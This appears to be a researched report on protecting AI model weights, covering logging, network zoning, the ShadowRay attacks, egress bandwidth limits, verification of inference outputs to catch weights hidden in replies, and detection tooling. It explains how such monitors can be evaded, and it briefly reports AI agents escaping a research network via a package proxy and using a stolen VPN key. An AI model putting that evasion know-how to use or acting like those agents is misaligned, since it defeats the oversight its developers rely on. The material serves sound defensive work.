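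Cost is a weak reason to leave gaps in the logs at this scale. At an assumed $2 per accelerator-hour, renting the cluster costs about $140 million a year, and sending every entry to both the SIEM and the archive would add only about 2.4%. Better reasons to filter are that analysts have to search through the entries and that sensors can slow down the machines.

Banerjee and Aarne would like developers to be able to show how each version of a model came from the last, which could mean saving its weights at every training step along with the data and settings used. For a model with 1 TB of weights and 100,000 training steps, the weights alone would take up 100,000 TB. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge the storage problem and call for more research. For deployment, they propose a log of who approved each model, what tests it had undergone and how it should behave, which would need much less storage.

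### How long to keep the records

Log retention should depend on how late organisations discover intrusions. ASD's ACSC notes that discovery can take up to 18 months. An organisation that keeps logs for 12 months would by then have lost those from the first six months of the intrusion, which probably include the record of how the intruder got in. RAND estimates that the most capable groups usually stay hidden for years, so even 18 months of logs may be too little for a developer whose model weights interest a state.

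The US government has nevertheless shortened its requirements. M-21-31 set baselines of 12 months of active storage and 18 months of cold storage for priority logs, according to Mondaq's *OMB Overhauls Federal Cyber Logging Requirements, Providing Clarity For Private Sector*. Cold storage is cheaper but takes longer to search.

*Cybersecurity* (2023), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that only three of 23 agencies had met all the logging requirements by the August 2023 deadline. Another 17 were in the lowest tier, although a single failing component was enough to put a whole agency there. Agencies blamed a lack of staff and technical difficulties, among other problems. In May 2026, all 19 of GAO's recommendations to individual agencies on logging were still open.

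That month the White House replaced the rules. In *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026), it conceded that keeping vast amounts of data without a clear use had "proved neither operationally feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies". Agencies must now keep logs immediately searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. The logs must show, among other things, which identity performed an operation, which objects it read or changed, and how an intruder moved between systems. Federal News Network's *CISA wants agencies to maximize ‘insight’ from cyber data logging* (2026) reports that agencies' plans are due on 18 November 2026.

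The new memorandum is inconsistent about the six-month minimum. Its maturity table requires only three months of searchable logs at Level 3, which every agency must reach within 320 days of CISA's guide. The table also introduces regular hashing of logs only at Level 3, whereas M-21-31 required it at the most basic tier. Agencies that failed to meet the old rules may find the new ones easier, but until they must reach Level 3, they could comply with logs that nobody has checked for tampering.

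These rules bind federal agencies, not private AI developers. The European Union's AI Act applies to companies, but its logging rules serve a different purpose. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to record events automatically while they operate. Articles 19 and 26 require companies that provide or use these systems to keep the logs for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. An amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

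The articles are meant to help people find out when a high-risk system has caused or may cause harm. A developer could fully comply with them and still have no record of who read its weights. Since a year of weight-read entries takes only about 2 gigabytes in the example above, developers have little reason not to keep them for several years.

### When the log is the leak

Logs of prompts are more sensitive than most security records because users may type in medical problems, passwords or company secrets. In January 2025, the cloud-security firm Wiz found that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had left a database open to the internet. Fortune (2025) reported that Wiz's researchers found it within minutes and needed no password. The database held more than a million log lines, including chat histories and secret keys. The entries went back to 6 January, according to TechNadu's *DeepSeek’s ClickHouse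 Database Publicly Exposed Millions of Logs Containing Chats, API Keys*, so they had accumulated in about three weeks.

DeepSeek secured the database soon after Wiz reported the exposure. Until then, outsiders could have taken full control over its operations, changing or deleting entries as well as reading them. A thief could also have tried the keys on other systems. Logging software should remove credentials before it saves an entry, though automatic filters miss some, particularly those that users paste into prompts.

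Stored prompts can be exposed by court orders as well as leaks. In May 2025, a US court hearing the New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI said its obligation to keep new logs ended that September. Deleting prompts sooner would protect users from both leaks and court orders, but defenders sometimes need the text. RAND's checklist for AI systems used inside an organisation calls for regular audits of interactions with a model, and auditors need the text of an instruction, not just its length, to recognise that it is malicious.

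Metadata is enough to detect most infrastructure attacks. The account, time, source address, model and number of tokens can reveal the sudden heavy use of a stolen key, even when the thief writes nothing that a content filter would flag. Leaving out the text also saves 1.3 TB a day in the cluster example, because it cuts each inference entry from 8,000 bytes to perhaps 500. A developer can keep the metadata for a year or more, and keep the text for perhaps 30 days, encrypted with a key that staff can use only with a second person's approval.

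ASD's ACSC warns that some malware stays on a network for 70 to 200 days before it does obvious harm. By then, text kept for only 30 days would no longer cover the start of the intrusion. That loss seems acceptable for members of the public, since their prompts seldom explain how someone entered the network.

An agent's tool calls need to be kept longer because they record what the agent did. Metadata might show that an agent ran a command at 14:12:50 but not whether the command evaluated a checkpoint or copied it elsewhere. For agents that work inside its own organization, a developer should keep each command and its arguments as long as other security logs. Keeping a command's output is harder to justify, since the agent may have opened a customer's files. The developer can store a hash of the output instead, which lets investigators check whether a file they later recover is the same one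 without the developer keeping another copy of the customer's data.

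## How is the network divided, and can limits on outgoing traffic keep weights in?

When a developer divides its network into zones, an intruder with a valid token for the weights store also needs a network path to it. Zones alone cannot keep the weights in, because some machines must both read the weights and answer users. Limiting how fast data can leave those machines may lengthen a theft from minutes to months.

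### Zones and the rules between them

The table shows an invented set of rules for five zones. Each row is a zone that starts connections, and each column is a zone that receives them.

| From / to | Staff | Research sandboxes | Training | Inference | Weight storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Staff** | Refuse | Submit experiments | Submit jobs | Refuse | Refuse |
| **Research sandboxes** | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
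| **Training** | Refuse | Run code and collect results | Same job only | Refuse | Read and write checkpoints |
| **Inference** | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Same model only | Read released models |
| **Weight storage** | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Copy between storage machines |

Of the 20 possible connections from one zone to another, the table allows five. Staff can submit work but cannot connect to the weights store, and the sandboxes cannot start a connection to anything. A real rule would also name a port, the number that identifies a service on a machine. The "Submit jobs" rule, for example, would let laptops reach the scheduler's submission port and nothing else in the training zone.

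A firewall set to default deny refuses any new connection that doesn't match a rule on its list of allowed ones. With default allow, the firewall accepts everything except the connections on a list of forbidden ones. A forgotten rule is easier to notice under default deny, because a job stops working and its owner complains. Under default allow, everything still works, so the gap may stay open until an intruder finds it.

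The rules control which zones may start a connection, but data flows both ways once it is open. The weights store in the table never starts a connection to another zone, yet it sends out a terabyte whenever a training job reads a large checkpoint.

The NIST guidance that Thiergart and colleagues adapt for their draft SL5 standard lists firewalls, virtualisation and encrypting traffic with different keys among the ways to separate zones. Developers often need the last two because one cluster may run workloads from several zones on the same machines, and a firewall between machines cannot separate those workloads.

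Kubernetes divides the network with network policies. It runs workloads in pods, which are groups of containers that share a network address. A policy selects pods by label, such as `zone: sandbox`, and lists the connections they may make or receive. Without any policy, every pod can connect to every other pod. Administrators who want default deny start with a policy that selects all pods and allows nothing, then add exceptions. If policies restrict the pods at both ends of a connection, the sender's policy must allow it as outgoing traffic and the receiver's must allow it as incoming traffic.

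Kubernetes leaves the enforcement of network policies to a separate network plug-in. If the plug-in does not support policies, Kubernetes still accepts them without an error, but they have no effect. Administrators can check by trying a connection that the rules forbid. They also need to restrict who can change labels, since relabeling a sandbox pod as a training pod moves it into the training zone.

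**Microsegmentation** applies separate rules to each workload or small group of workloads inside a zone, as in the table's "same job only" entry. In a training zone of 1,000 machines with no internal rules, an intruder on one machine can try to connect to the other 999. If each job uses 16 machines and may connect only within itself, the intruder can try only 15. The rules have to change whenever a job starts or ends, so software usually writes them from the scheduler's list of jobs. An intruder who controls that software can open any connection. Accelerators may also have their own network links that bypass the host machine's rules.

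### Indirect paths

Firewall rules that are each reasonable can together open a path to the weights. Suppose researchers want to run code from the sandboxes in the training zone without copying it by hand. Administrators add a build service, which turns the code into installable packages and puts them on the training machines. This takes two new rules, one allowing connections from the sandboxes to the build service and one from the build service to training. The firewall still blocks direct connections from a sandbox to training or the weights store, but an intruder who takes over the build service from a sandbox can then reach the training machines and read checkpoints there. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left their research network through a different kind of shared service, a package proxy.

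Administrators can look for these paths by treating the rules as a graph, with a point for each zone or service and an arrow for each allowed connection. A program starts at the sandboxes and follows the arrows, marking each point it reaches, until it finds no new ones.

With the original table, the search ends immediately because no connections are allowed out of the sandboxes. After the change, the search reaches the build service in the first round, training in the second and weight storage in the third. A person could spot this path in a table of five zones, but 200 zones and services have 39,800 possible direct connections.

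A path in the graph does not prove that an attack would work, since the intruder also needs a software flaw or a credential at each step. The search is more useful for deciding what to protect first. Here, every path from the sandboxes to the weights goes through the build service, so administrators should patch and monitor it as carefully as the weights store.

They could also have the training machines fetch finished packages from a store, so that the build service no longer needs to connect to those machines. An intruder could still put malicious code in a package, and network rules cannot distinguish a good package from a bad one, so the training machines would also have to check that a reviewer had signed each package.

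The graph can also be missing arrows. An account with permission to edit network policies can connect any two zones. A stolen key to a virtual private network (VPN) can put an outsider's machine inside a zone, and OpenAI's agents used such a key in the Hugging Face intrusion. A search of the firewall's rules alone would find neither path.

### ShadowRay

In the ShadowRay attacks, intruders could connect directly to the clusters because the owners had left them exposed to the internet. Ray is open-source software that spreads Python programs across the machines of a cluster. Anyone who can connect to its job interface can run code on the cluster. Ray's documentation tells users to enforce security and isolation outside the cluster, and warns that encrypting traffic does not replace network isolation.

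On 26 March 2024, the security company Oligo Security disclosed that attackers had been taking over exposed Ray clusters. It reported thousands of compromised servers and hundreds of compromised clusters, each with many machines. The earliest evidence dated from 5 September 2023. Most of the clusters contained cryptocurrency miners or programs that gave the attackers remote control. The clusters appealed to attackers because renting a single GPU machine from Amazon could cost up to $858,480 a year.

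Oligo Security also found database passwords, keys to OpenAI and Hugging Face accounts, and a Ray component with administrator permissions over Kubernetes. It warned that attackers could have stolen or altered models, but its examples show cryptocurrency mining and exposed or stolen credentials.

Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, disputed that there was a vulnerability, because running submitted code is Ray's purpose. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022*, the flaw's entry in the US government's vulnerability database, records the objection. Many security scanners ignore disputed entries, so some users never received a warning. Anyscale had documented that Ray needs a trusted network, but Oligo Security found that official deployment guides encouraged users to make the dashboard available on every network interface. Users who followed those guides could expose their clusters without realising it.

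The exposure later grew. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second campaign, by different attackers, that may have begun in September 2024. It gives the number of Ray servers open to the internet as more than 230,000 in one passage and over 200,000 in another, compared with a few thousand during the first campaign. Some of these servers were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, and the report describes only "a portion" as confirmed vulnerable or already compromised. Lumelsky and Elbaz work for Oligo, which sells protection against such attacks, and this is another reason not to read the larger number as a count of victims.

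Once inside, the attackers used Ray's scheduler to run their software on every machine in a cluster. Microsegmentation within the cluster would have done little to stop this, because the scheduler has to reach all the machines. A default-deny rule at the cluster's edge would have kept the attackers from reaching the scheduler.

Ray had no built-in login until November 2025. Saglam (2025), writing for Anyscale, announced the feature in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, but users still have to turn it on. In *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (2026), Saglam says Anyscale is working to make it the default, and warns that every machine inside the network boundary is in effect authorised to submit work.

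That warning came after CISA reported attacks on a different flaw in Ray. A malicious web page could make a developer's browser send commands to a copy of Ray running on the same laptop. This could work even if the laptop accepted no connections from outside, because the browser was inside the boundary and ran code from the web page. Ray's developers had fixed the flaw in November 2025. CISA added it to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 17 August 2026 and gave US civilian agencies three days to act.

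Some suppliers now apply network isolation automatically. Red Hat says version 3.0 of its OpenShift AI platform does so for every Ray cluster created on it. Automatic isolation would probably have prevented more of the ShadowRay intrusions than additional documentation.

### How long does it take a terabyte to leave?

Even with good zone rules, an intruder may reach a machine that can both read the weights and send data out. Defenders can then rely on the size of the file. The time needed to send it is

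`t = 8S/B`

where t is the time in seconds, S is the size in bytes and B is the speed limit in bits per second. The 8 is the number of bits in a byte. For 1 TB of weights, 8S is 8 trillion bits.

| Limit on outgoing traffic | Time in seconds | Time to send 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 800 | About 13 minutes |
| 100 Mbit/s | 80,000 | About 22 hours |
| 1 Mbit/s | 8,000,000 | About 93 days |

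A rate limiter enforces the limit B by keeping an allowance that grows at rate B up to a maximum and shrinks by the size of each outgoing packet. When the allowance runs out, the limiter delays or drops packets. Over t seconds, the data leaving cannot exceed the maximum allowance plus B × t, however the sender spaces the packets.

The limit has to apply to the total traffic leaving the zone. If a developer instead limits each of 1,000 inference servers to 1 Mbit/s, an intruder who controls all of them can send a different piece of the weights from each. Together the servers can send 1 Gbit/s, which is enough to move a terabyte of weights out in about two hours and 13 minutes.

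A thief can also reduce S by storing each number in the model less precisely, as developers often do to shrink models. Going from 16 bits per number to four would cut the file to 250 GB and the time at 1 Mbit/s to 23 days. The copy would probably perform somewhat worse but still be valuable, so a developer should base the limit on the smallest useful version of the model.

How low the limit should be depends on how quickly defenders notice an intrusion. If discovery takes 18 months, the longest time that the Australian Signals Directorate's logging guide mentions, the limit must be below about 0.17 Mbit/s to keep an attacker from sending out 1 TB first. If defenders reliably notice within a week, a limit of about 13 Mbit/s is enough. Better detection therefore lets a developer allow more legitimate traffic. Slowing the theft also helps because a model stolen over months or years may no longer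 be valuable when the copy is complete, as *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) points out.

Anthropic introduced preliminary egress bandwidth limits with its ASL-3 protections in May 2025. The company said it expected to lower the limits until even an attacker with otherwise extensive access would find it very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed. Working on the limits had also made the company trace what data was leaving its systems, which helped with detection. Anthropic did not publish the limits, so outsiders cannot do the calculation above for its models.

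Bandwidth limits do very little for small secrets. A 2-kilobyte file of keys takes 0.016 seconds to send at 1 Mbit/s.

### Weight enclaves

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues takes the idea furthest. In its design, the weights sit in enclaves inside a larger network that has no outside connection, and hardware caps how fast data can leave an enclave for that larger network. An intruder who controls a server can switch off a limiter running on it, but cannot reconfigure a separate device that accepts no commands from the server. The cap is supposed to work even if every other control fails and nobody notices the theft.

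Limits on outgoing traffic can keep weights in only if the weights are far larger than the output that legitimately has to leave. Where they are not, the draft says developers need other controls. It also suggests ways to reduce the output. Developers can move systems that exchange a lot of data with the model into the enclave. Servers can summarise results before sending them out, and remove the model's reasoning text from its answers. If a model writes 9,000 tokens of reasoning for every 1,000 tokens of answer, removing the reasoning cuts this traffic by 90%. The model could also send out only a plan for an experiment, which less capable models outside the enclave would carry out.

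The draft does not yet give a number for the cap, leaving the thresholds to be set according to the model's size and the expected attacker.

Training across several sites would become much harder. In ordinary distributed training, groups of machines work on different data and regularly exchange weight updates that can be about as large as the weights themselves. The draft confines each enclave to a single facility and forbids direct network connections between enclaves. Any transfer too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted physical media, such as a drive carried by courier.

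A courier who delivers a 1 TB drive every day moves as much data as a 93 Mbit/s connection. The delay is the larger problem, because a training run of 100,000 steps that exchanged updates after every step would take 274 years at one delivery a day. Each site would therefore have to train for a long time between exchanges. Thiergart and colleagues speculatively suggest reinforcement learning with one exchange a day, but say that training over several sites may prove infeasible. They are also unsure whether any long-distance connection can be secured against a state, even with two encryption devices from different suppliers in series.

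Companies that have already spread their computing power over several locations would lose some of its value, so they are unlikely to adopt this rule until they believe a state is trying to steal their models. A developer with one large site would lose much less.

### Services that have to send a lot of data

A public chatbot could not run in an SL5 enclave, because the surrounding network has no outside connections. The draft is mainly for a laboratory close to automating its own AI research, whose models would be worth more for internal work than for sale. Today's developers earn money by answering users, and a popular service sends out far more than 1 Mbit/s.

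Rinberg and colleagues use the example of a 1 TB model that sends out 1 TB of text a day, or 500 million messages at their assumed average of 2 kilobytes each. This traffic averages 93 Mbit/s, so a bandwidth limit below that would cut off customers. An intruder who controlled the inference servers and could use all of this traffic could copy out the weights in about a day.

Rinberg and colleagues propose a defence that checks whether the model really produced each reply. Filters can catch long strings of numbers, or text to which a language model assigns low probability, but the researchers consider both kinds of filter easy for a capable attacker to evade.

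It works because a language model's randomness is repeatable. The model writes one token at a time. At each position it calculates a probability for every possible token, and the software picks one using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. The same model with the same prompt and seed should therefore produce the same reply. The check has four steps:

1. The server that passes replies to users logs each prompt, reply and seed.
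2. A separate verification server chooses a random sample of these records, so an intruder cannot know which replies it will check.
3. It runs each sampled prompt and reply through a trusted copy of the model, and calculates how likely the recorded seed was to produce each token.
4. Security staff investigate replies with too many unlikely tokens.

A model can check a reply more efficiently than it can write one, because it must write tokens one after another but can evaluate all the tokens of a finished reply in one pass. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that, for short texts, checking makes three to five times better use of the hardware.

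Uncompromised servers also produce mismatches, because computers round the results of arithmetic and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Occasionally this changes which token the software picks. In the experiments, rounding could have changed the token at about 2% of positions. The verifier has to accept these alternatives, so an intruder could still hide some data by choosing among them.

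Rinberg and colleagues calculated the most that a reply could leak without triggering the check, whatever the method of attack. If the verifier would accept n different tokens at some position, the choice among them can convey at most log2(n) bits, which is zero when only one token is acceptable. Adding up these limits for every position gives the limit for the whole reply.

They tested four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts and replies of up to 500 tokens. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check cut the possible leak to less than 0.5% of its size without the check, so the theft in the example would take more than 200 days instead of one. In the earlier formula, the intruder's usable speed falls from 93 Mbit/s to less than 0.5 Mbit/s, while customers keep the full service.

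The false-alarm rate is less clear, because the paper's abstract puts it below 1% while its list of contributions gives 0.01%. For a million honest tokens, the first figure allows up to 10,000 false alarms and the second means about 100.

The result also depends on several controls already described. Rinberg and colleagues assume that nobody can alter the logs, that the verification server is secure, and that weights can leave only through replies. The check would not detect weights leaving through another connection, or someone carrying away a disk. They also designed it for ordinary token-by-token generation, whereas many services now use a faster method in which a smaller model drafts several tokens at once.

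### From a bound to a working alarm

Even with a limit on leakage, security staff need a rule for when to act. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested a rule that raises an alarm for each token in the 2025 scheme's most suspicious category. The rule raised alarms on between 98% and 100% of harmless streams of 250 replies, and missed every stream from the weaker of two simulated attackers, who did not know the seed. The test is somewhat unfair to the 2025 scheme, which had left open how to combine evidence from many tokens. Keri Warr, who works at Anthropic, is an author of both papers.

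Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues combine it across whole replies. They first measure how often harmless replies contain a mismatch that rounding does not easily explain, and use a cautious upper estimate of that rate, q. The monitor starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after every reply by

`1 + λ(A − q)`

where A is 1 if the reply contains such a mismatch and 0 if it does not, and λ determines how strongly the score reacts. Suppose q is 0.05 and λ is 5. A reply with a mismatch multiplies the score by 5.75, and a reply without one multiplies it by 0.75. If 5% of replies have a mismatch, as expected, the score tends to shrink. If an attack raises the share to 30%, the score typically passes 200 after about 16 replies.

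The actual monitor adjusts λ as it runs and averages seven such scores, each for a different size of mismatch. It raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. If future harmless traffic resembles the traffic used for calibration, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, no matter how long the monitor runs. A change in users' prompts or in the serving software could break that condition, and the developer would then have to recalibrate the monitor.

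In tests on four open models, the monitor caught the attacker who did not know the seed in every stream, after a median of 6 to 14 replies, and raised no false alarms. A stronger attacker who knew the seed could imitate harmless mismatches more closely. The table shows how often the monitor caught this attacker within 250 replies.

| Model | Caught at the lowest leak rate tested | Caught at the highest leak rate tested |
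|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.6% | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0% | 0% |

The monitor never detected the stronger attacker on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model used for the 200-fold slowdown result in the 2025 paper. This is consistent with that earlier result, which limits how much can leak but does not guarantee detection. The highest leak rate tested on this model was about 0.03 bits per token. At four bytes per token, a service sending 1 TB of text a day produces roughly 250 billion tokens daily, so stealing a 1 TB model at that leak rate would take almost three years.

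Limits on outgoing traffic protect short secrets much less than they protect weights. The private key for ES256, the signature method in the sample token earlier, is 256 bits long. At the same rate, an attacker could extract it in about 8,400 tokens, or 17 replies of 500 tokens. Developers should therefore keep signing keys in hardware security modules rather than on inference servers.

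## What do endpoint and extended detection tools detect?

Endpoint and extended detection tools detect sequences of behaviour that resemble an attack, even when other controls allowed every step. Someone who copies model weights out slowly enough to stay under a bandwidth limit still has to start programs, read files and open connections on some machine. Ordinary work involves the same actions, though, so staff have to find a few real attacks among many false alarms.

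### From sensor to alert

An EDR sensor on a Linux server runs with administrator rights. The kernel, the core of the operating system, notifies it when a program starts, opens a file, makes a network connection or changes its privileges. Many sensors receive these notifications through eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the kernel after checking them for unsafe operations. The sensor labels each event with the user, the container and the parent process (the program that started the one responsible for the event), then sends the record to a central service.

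The invented records below come from a machine that converts datasets uploaded by outsiders.

| Time | Event | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Process start | `python convert.py`, process 700, user `worker` |
| 09:14:05 | Process start | `sh` (a command shell), process 731, parent 700 |
| 09:14:05 | File access | Process 731 read the machine's service token |
| 09:14:06 | Process start | `curl` (a download tool), process 735, parent 731 |
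| 09:14:06 | Connection | Process 735 connected to 203.0.113.9, outside the organisation |
| 09:14:09 | Privilege change | Process 731 changed from `worker` to `root`, the administrator |

None of these records proves an attack, because engineers open shells and legitimate programs read tokens. A behaviour rule looks for the combination:

1. A dataset converter starts a shell. The detection software stores the shell's process number.
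2. The shell, or a program it started, reads a credential.
3. Within 60 seconds of the shell starting, one of these programs connects to an outside address.

The rule raises an alert at 09:14:06 and attaches the whole process chain. If the developer has set the rule to block, the sensor can kill the shell three seconds before it would gain administrator rights.

A rule like this misses an intruder whose code runs entirely inside the Python process without starting a shell. Elastic, which sells EDR and SIEM software, therefore recommends rules that detect outcomes, such as a program collecting credentials or contacting an unusual destination. It advises customers to keep those rules on even for approved AI agents, and to reduce unneeded alerts by adjusting the rules for routine mechanics such as package installs.

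Signatures, which match a known file or command, are easier to write but narrower. *338 million attack simulations reveal the state of enterprise defense* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports how often defences blocked Mimikatz, a well-known Windows tool for stealing passwords. They blocked it 94% of the time when it read the memory of the Windows process that handles logins, 17% when it used other parts of memory, and 3% when it read the registry, where Windows keeps its settings. All three methods give the thief credentials, but the first is the best known. The data come from Picus Labs, which sells attack simulations. Picus also found that defences blocked 69% of simulated actions overall but only 37% once the attacker was inside, and stopped about one in ten attempts to map the network.

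A sensor can kill a process, quarantine a file, copy memory for investigators, or isolate the machine by cutting every connection except the one to the sensor's control service. Intruders often try to disable sensors, so alarms for missing log entries should also cover missing sensor reports.

### Joining machines, accounts and clouds

If someone uses the stolen service token on another machine, the evidence is in the logs of the identity system and the storage service. XDR automatically matches identifiers across logs, as the investigator did by hand in the logging example, and groups the records into one incident. It can also respond in more places than a sensor can, for example by ending a login session or disabling an account.

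Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested one way of combining the signals. Each account, machine or job has a risk score r between 0 and 1. When a signal of weight w arrives, the score becomes

`1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)`

Suppose an account's job starts an unexpected shell (weight 0.3), the account's token appears at a new address (0.4), and the account then reads a whole checkpoint (0.5). Its score rises from 0 to 0.3, then 0.58, then 0.79. The system raises an alert at 0.7, so the three signals together trigger one, although none would alone. Signals from rules that fire often count for less. In Canale's tests, this cut false alarms from 290 to 30 a day without reducing the share of attacks found.

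The score halves every six hours, so an intruder who waits a day after the second step resumes with a score of about 0.04. A longer half-life would catch intruders who wait longer, but when Canale raised it from one hour to 24, false alarms rose from 9.7 to 120 a day. This trade-off seriously limits detection of the state groups that RAND expects to stay hidden for years.

Canale ran these tests in a simulation modelled on Google's published infrastructure, with 35 log sources and 26 types of attack. The system also passed part of each signal's weight to linked accounts and machines. At ten false alarms a day, this raised detection of attacks that crossed several systems from 62% to 81%, but detection of attacks visible in a single system rose only from 63% to 66%. The links depend on accurate records of who owns what, and removing the device inventory produced 64% more false alarms. Canale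 calls the positive results best cases, because the simulated company logged everything and had every identifier it needed.

A SIEM can make the same connections if someone writes the rules, whereas an XDR vendor writes and updates most of them. But there may be no vendor rules for the logs of a developer's own job scheduler, agent software or weights store. To monitor those logs, the developer still needs a SIEM and staff who know what normal use looks like.

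### Ten attacks in ten million events

Suppose a developer's systems produce 10 million events a day, 10 of them malicious. A detector flags 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Each day it produces

- 10 × 0.99 = 9.9 true alerts
- 9,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000 false alerts

Fewer than one alert in 1,000 is real. If each alert took five minutes to check, checking them all would take more than 100 analysts working eight-hour shifts. The cluster in the logging example produced 7 billion entries a day, which would mean 7 million false alerts a day at the same false-alert rate.

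Detecting more malicious events barely helps here, since catching all of them would add only 0.1 true alerts a day. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would remove 9,000 false alerts a day.

Requiring two signals before raising an alert also cuts false alarms. If the signals are independent and each has the rates above, 10 × 0.99² = 9.8 true alerts remain, along with 10 million × 0.001² = 10 false ones. About half of the alerts are real, and one analyst could check them in under two hours.

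In practice, signals are seldom independent. An engineer who is called at 2 a.m. to repair a cluster logs in at an unusual hour, opens a shell on an unfamiliar machine and reads many files, so one harmless cause triggers several rules. The number of false alerts therefore depends on how often the second signal is wrong when the first is.

| Share of the first signal's false alarms that the second repeats | False alerts per day |
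|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 10 |
| 1% | 100 |
| 10% | 1,000 |
| 50% | 5,000 |

At 10%, a second signal loses most of the benefit it would have if it were independent. Canale's formula has the same weakness, because it adds up related signals as if each were new evidence. Information of a different kind can help more than another alarm. For example, a rota showing that the engineer was on call would explain the login, the shell and the file reads.

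Requiring two signals to agree also misses attacks when the detection rate is below 99%. If two independent signals each detect 40% of malicious events, requiring both will detect only 16%, or 1.6 of the 10.

Detection gets worse as a company grows, even if computing power isn't a constraint. When Canale multiplied the simulated company's people and traffic by ten, the processing needed per event stayed the same, but the share of attacks that one of the better systems found within a limit of ten false alarms a day fell from 62% to 32%.

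### The MITRE tests

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, tests detection products by imitating known hacking groups step by step. Eleven vendors took part in its latest evaluation of enterprise products, published in December 2025 (MITRE, 2025). One scenario copied Scattered Spider, a criminal group that tricks people into giving up their logins and abuses cloud services. It was the first scenario in the series to include attacks within cloud infrastructure. The other copied Mustang Panda, a Chinese state espionage group that uses custom malware.

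MITRE publishes what each product reported at each step but does not calculate scores. IT-Administrator's *EDR und XDR*, an analysis in the German trade press, counted only alerts that identified the attacker's aim and technique, and excluded those that appeared after a vendor had changed its settings during the test.

| Scenario | Steps | Median product reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered Spider (identity and cloud) | 62 | 21 | 34% |
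| Mustang Panda (malware) | 28 | 19 | 68% |
| Both | 90 | 33 | 37% |

A product can miss most steps of an attack and still detect the attack. If it had an independent 37% chance of reporting each step, it would report at least one step in 99% of ten-step attacks. But one vendor's product reported 23 of the 28 malware steps and none of the 62 identity and cloud steps, so misses cluster by type of attack. The identity and cloud results are more relevant to a developer that keeps weights in cloud storage behind identity tokens.

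Three products reported 89 or 90 of the 90 steps without a false alarm, so a high detection rate does not have to come with many false alarms. By the strict count, the eleven products raised 40 false alarms in total. A product in the top third for detection raised 12 of them, and two with below-average detection raised nine each. These numbers are too small and artificial to give a false-alarm rate, since MITRE planted only a limited set of harmless activities.

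The tests probably overstate how well the products work. Vendors learn months ahead which attacker groups MITRE will imitate, though MITRE's technical lead told Dark Reading that vendors do not know which techniques it will pick from the published list. IT-Administrator adds that the test network lacks the old systems and accumulated exceptions that cause the most trouble in real companies. The test network resembles an AI training cluster even less than it resembles a real company's network.

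MITRE also tested whether products could block attacks. According to Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*, many vendors had a blind spot for devices without a sensor. MITRE dropped a test in which the attacker altered an identity provider's trust settings, because the attack was too hard to distinguish from legitimate administration. The lack of a test is worrying because an intruder who can make that change may be able to log in as anyone.

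Vendors' summaries need checking against the data. Cybereason claims perfect detection and protection with no false positives, but Forrester reports that it was one of three vendors whose products blocked activity in a test that contained only harmless activity.

Participation in MITRE's test fell from 30 vendors in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025, according to *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026). Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks skipped the 2025 round, saying they wanted to use their resources elsewhere. MITRE's chief technology officer conceded that the team may have made the test too hard. Palo Alto Networks has since joined CrowdStrike, Sophos and others in a British programme run by SE Labs, which expects to publish results in January 2027.

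Other testers publish less about failures. AV-Comparatives (2026) certified nine products, including one from Palo Alto Networks, in a May 2026 detection test. It names only the products that pass, so a buyer cannot tell whether a missing product failed or never entered.

### Language models that sort alerts

Developers and security vendors increasingly use language models to decide which alerts a person should read, and Hugging Face used one to help spot the July 2026 intrusion. Elastic advertises that its security team cut the time to sort an alert from 30 minutes to under three. That figure doesn't measure how many attacks the model dismissed, and independent studies of this report widely different results.

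In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 correctly sorted 98 of 100 alerts. But half of the alerts were real attacks, a far higher share than in practice, and each came with a selected recording of network traffic, so the model did not have to find the relevant traffic itself.

In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) required GPT-4.1, an older model, to search for its own evidence when investigating alerts. They replayed four days of recorded logs through a SIEM and gave the model 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of them from an attack. They tried five common ways of organising the model's work. The simplest performed best, wrongly dismissing 40.4% of the attack alerts, while the worst dismissed 70.2%.

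The model often treated an empty search as evidence that an alert was harmless. With one method, it dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned a record. Searches could also return nothing because a machine had stopped sending logs, so gaps in logging may lead a model to dismiss alerts that need attention.

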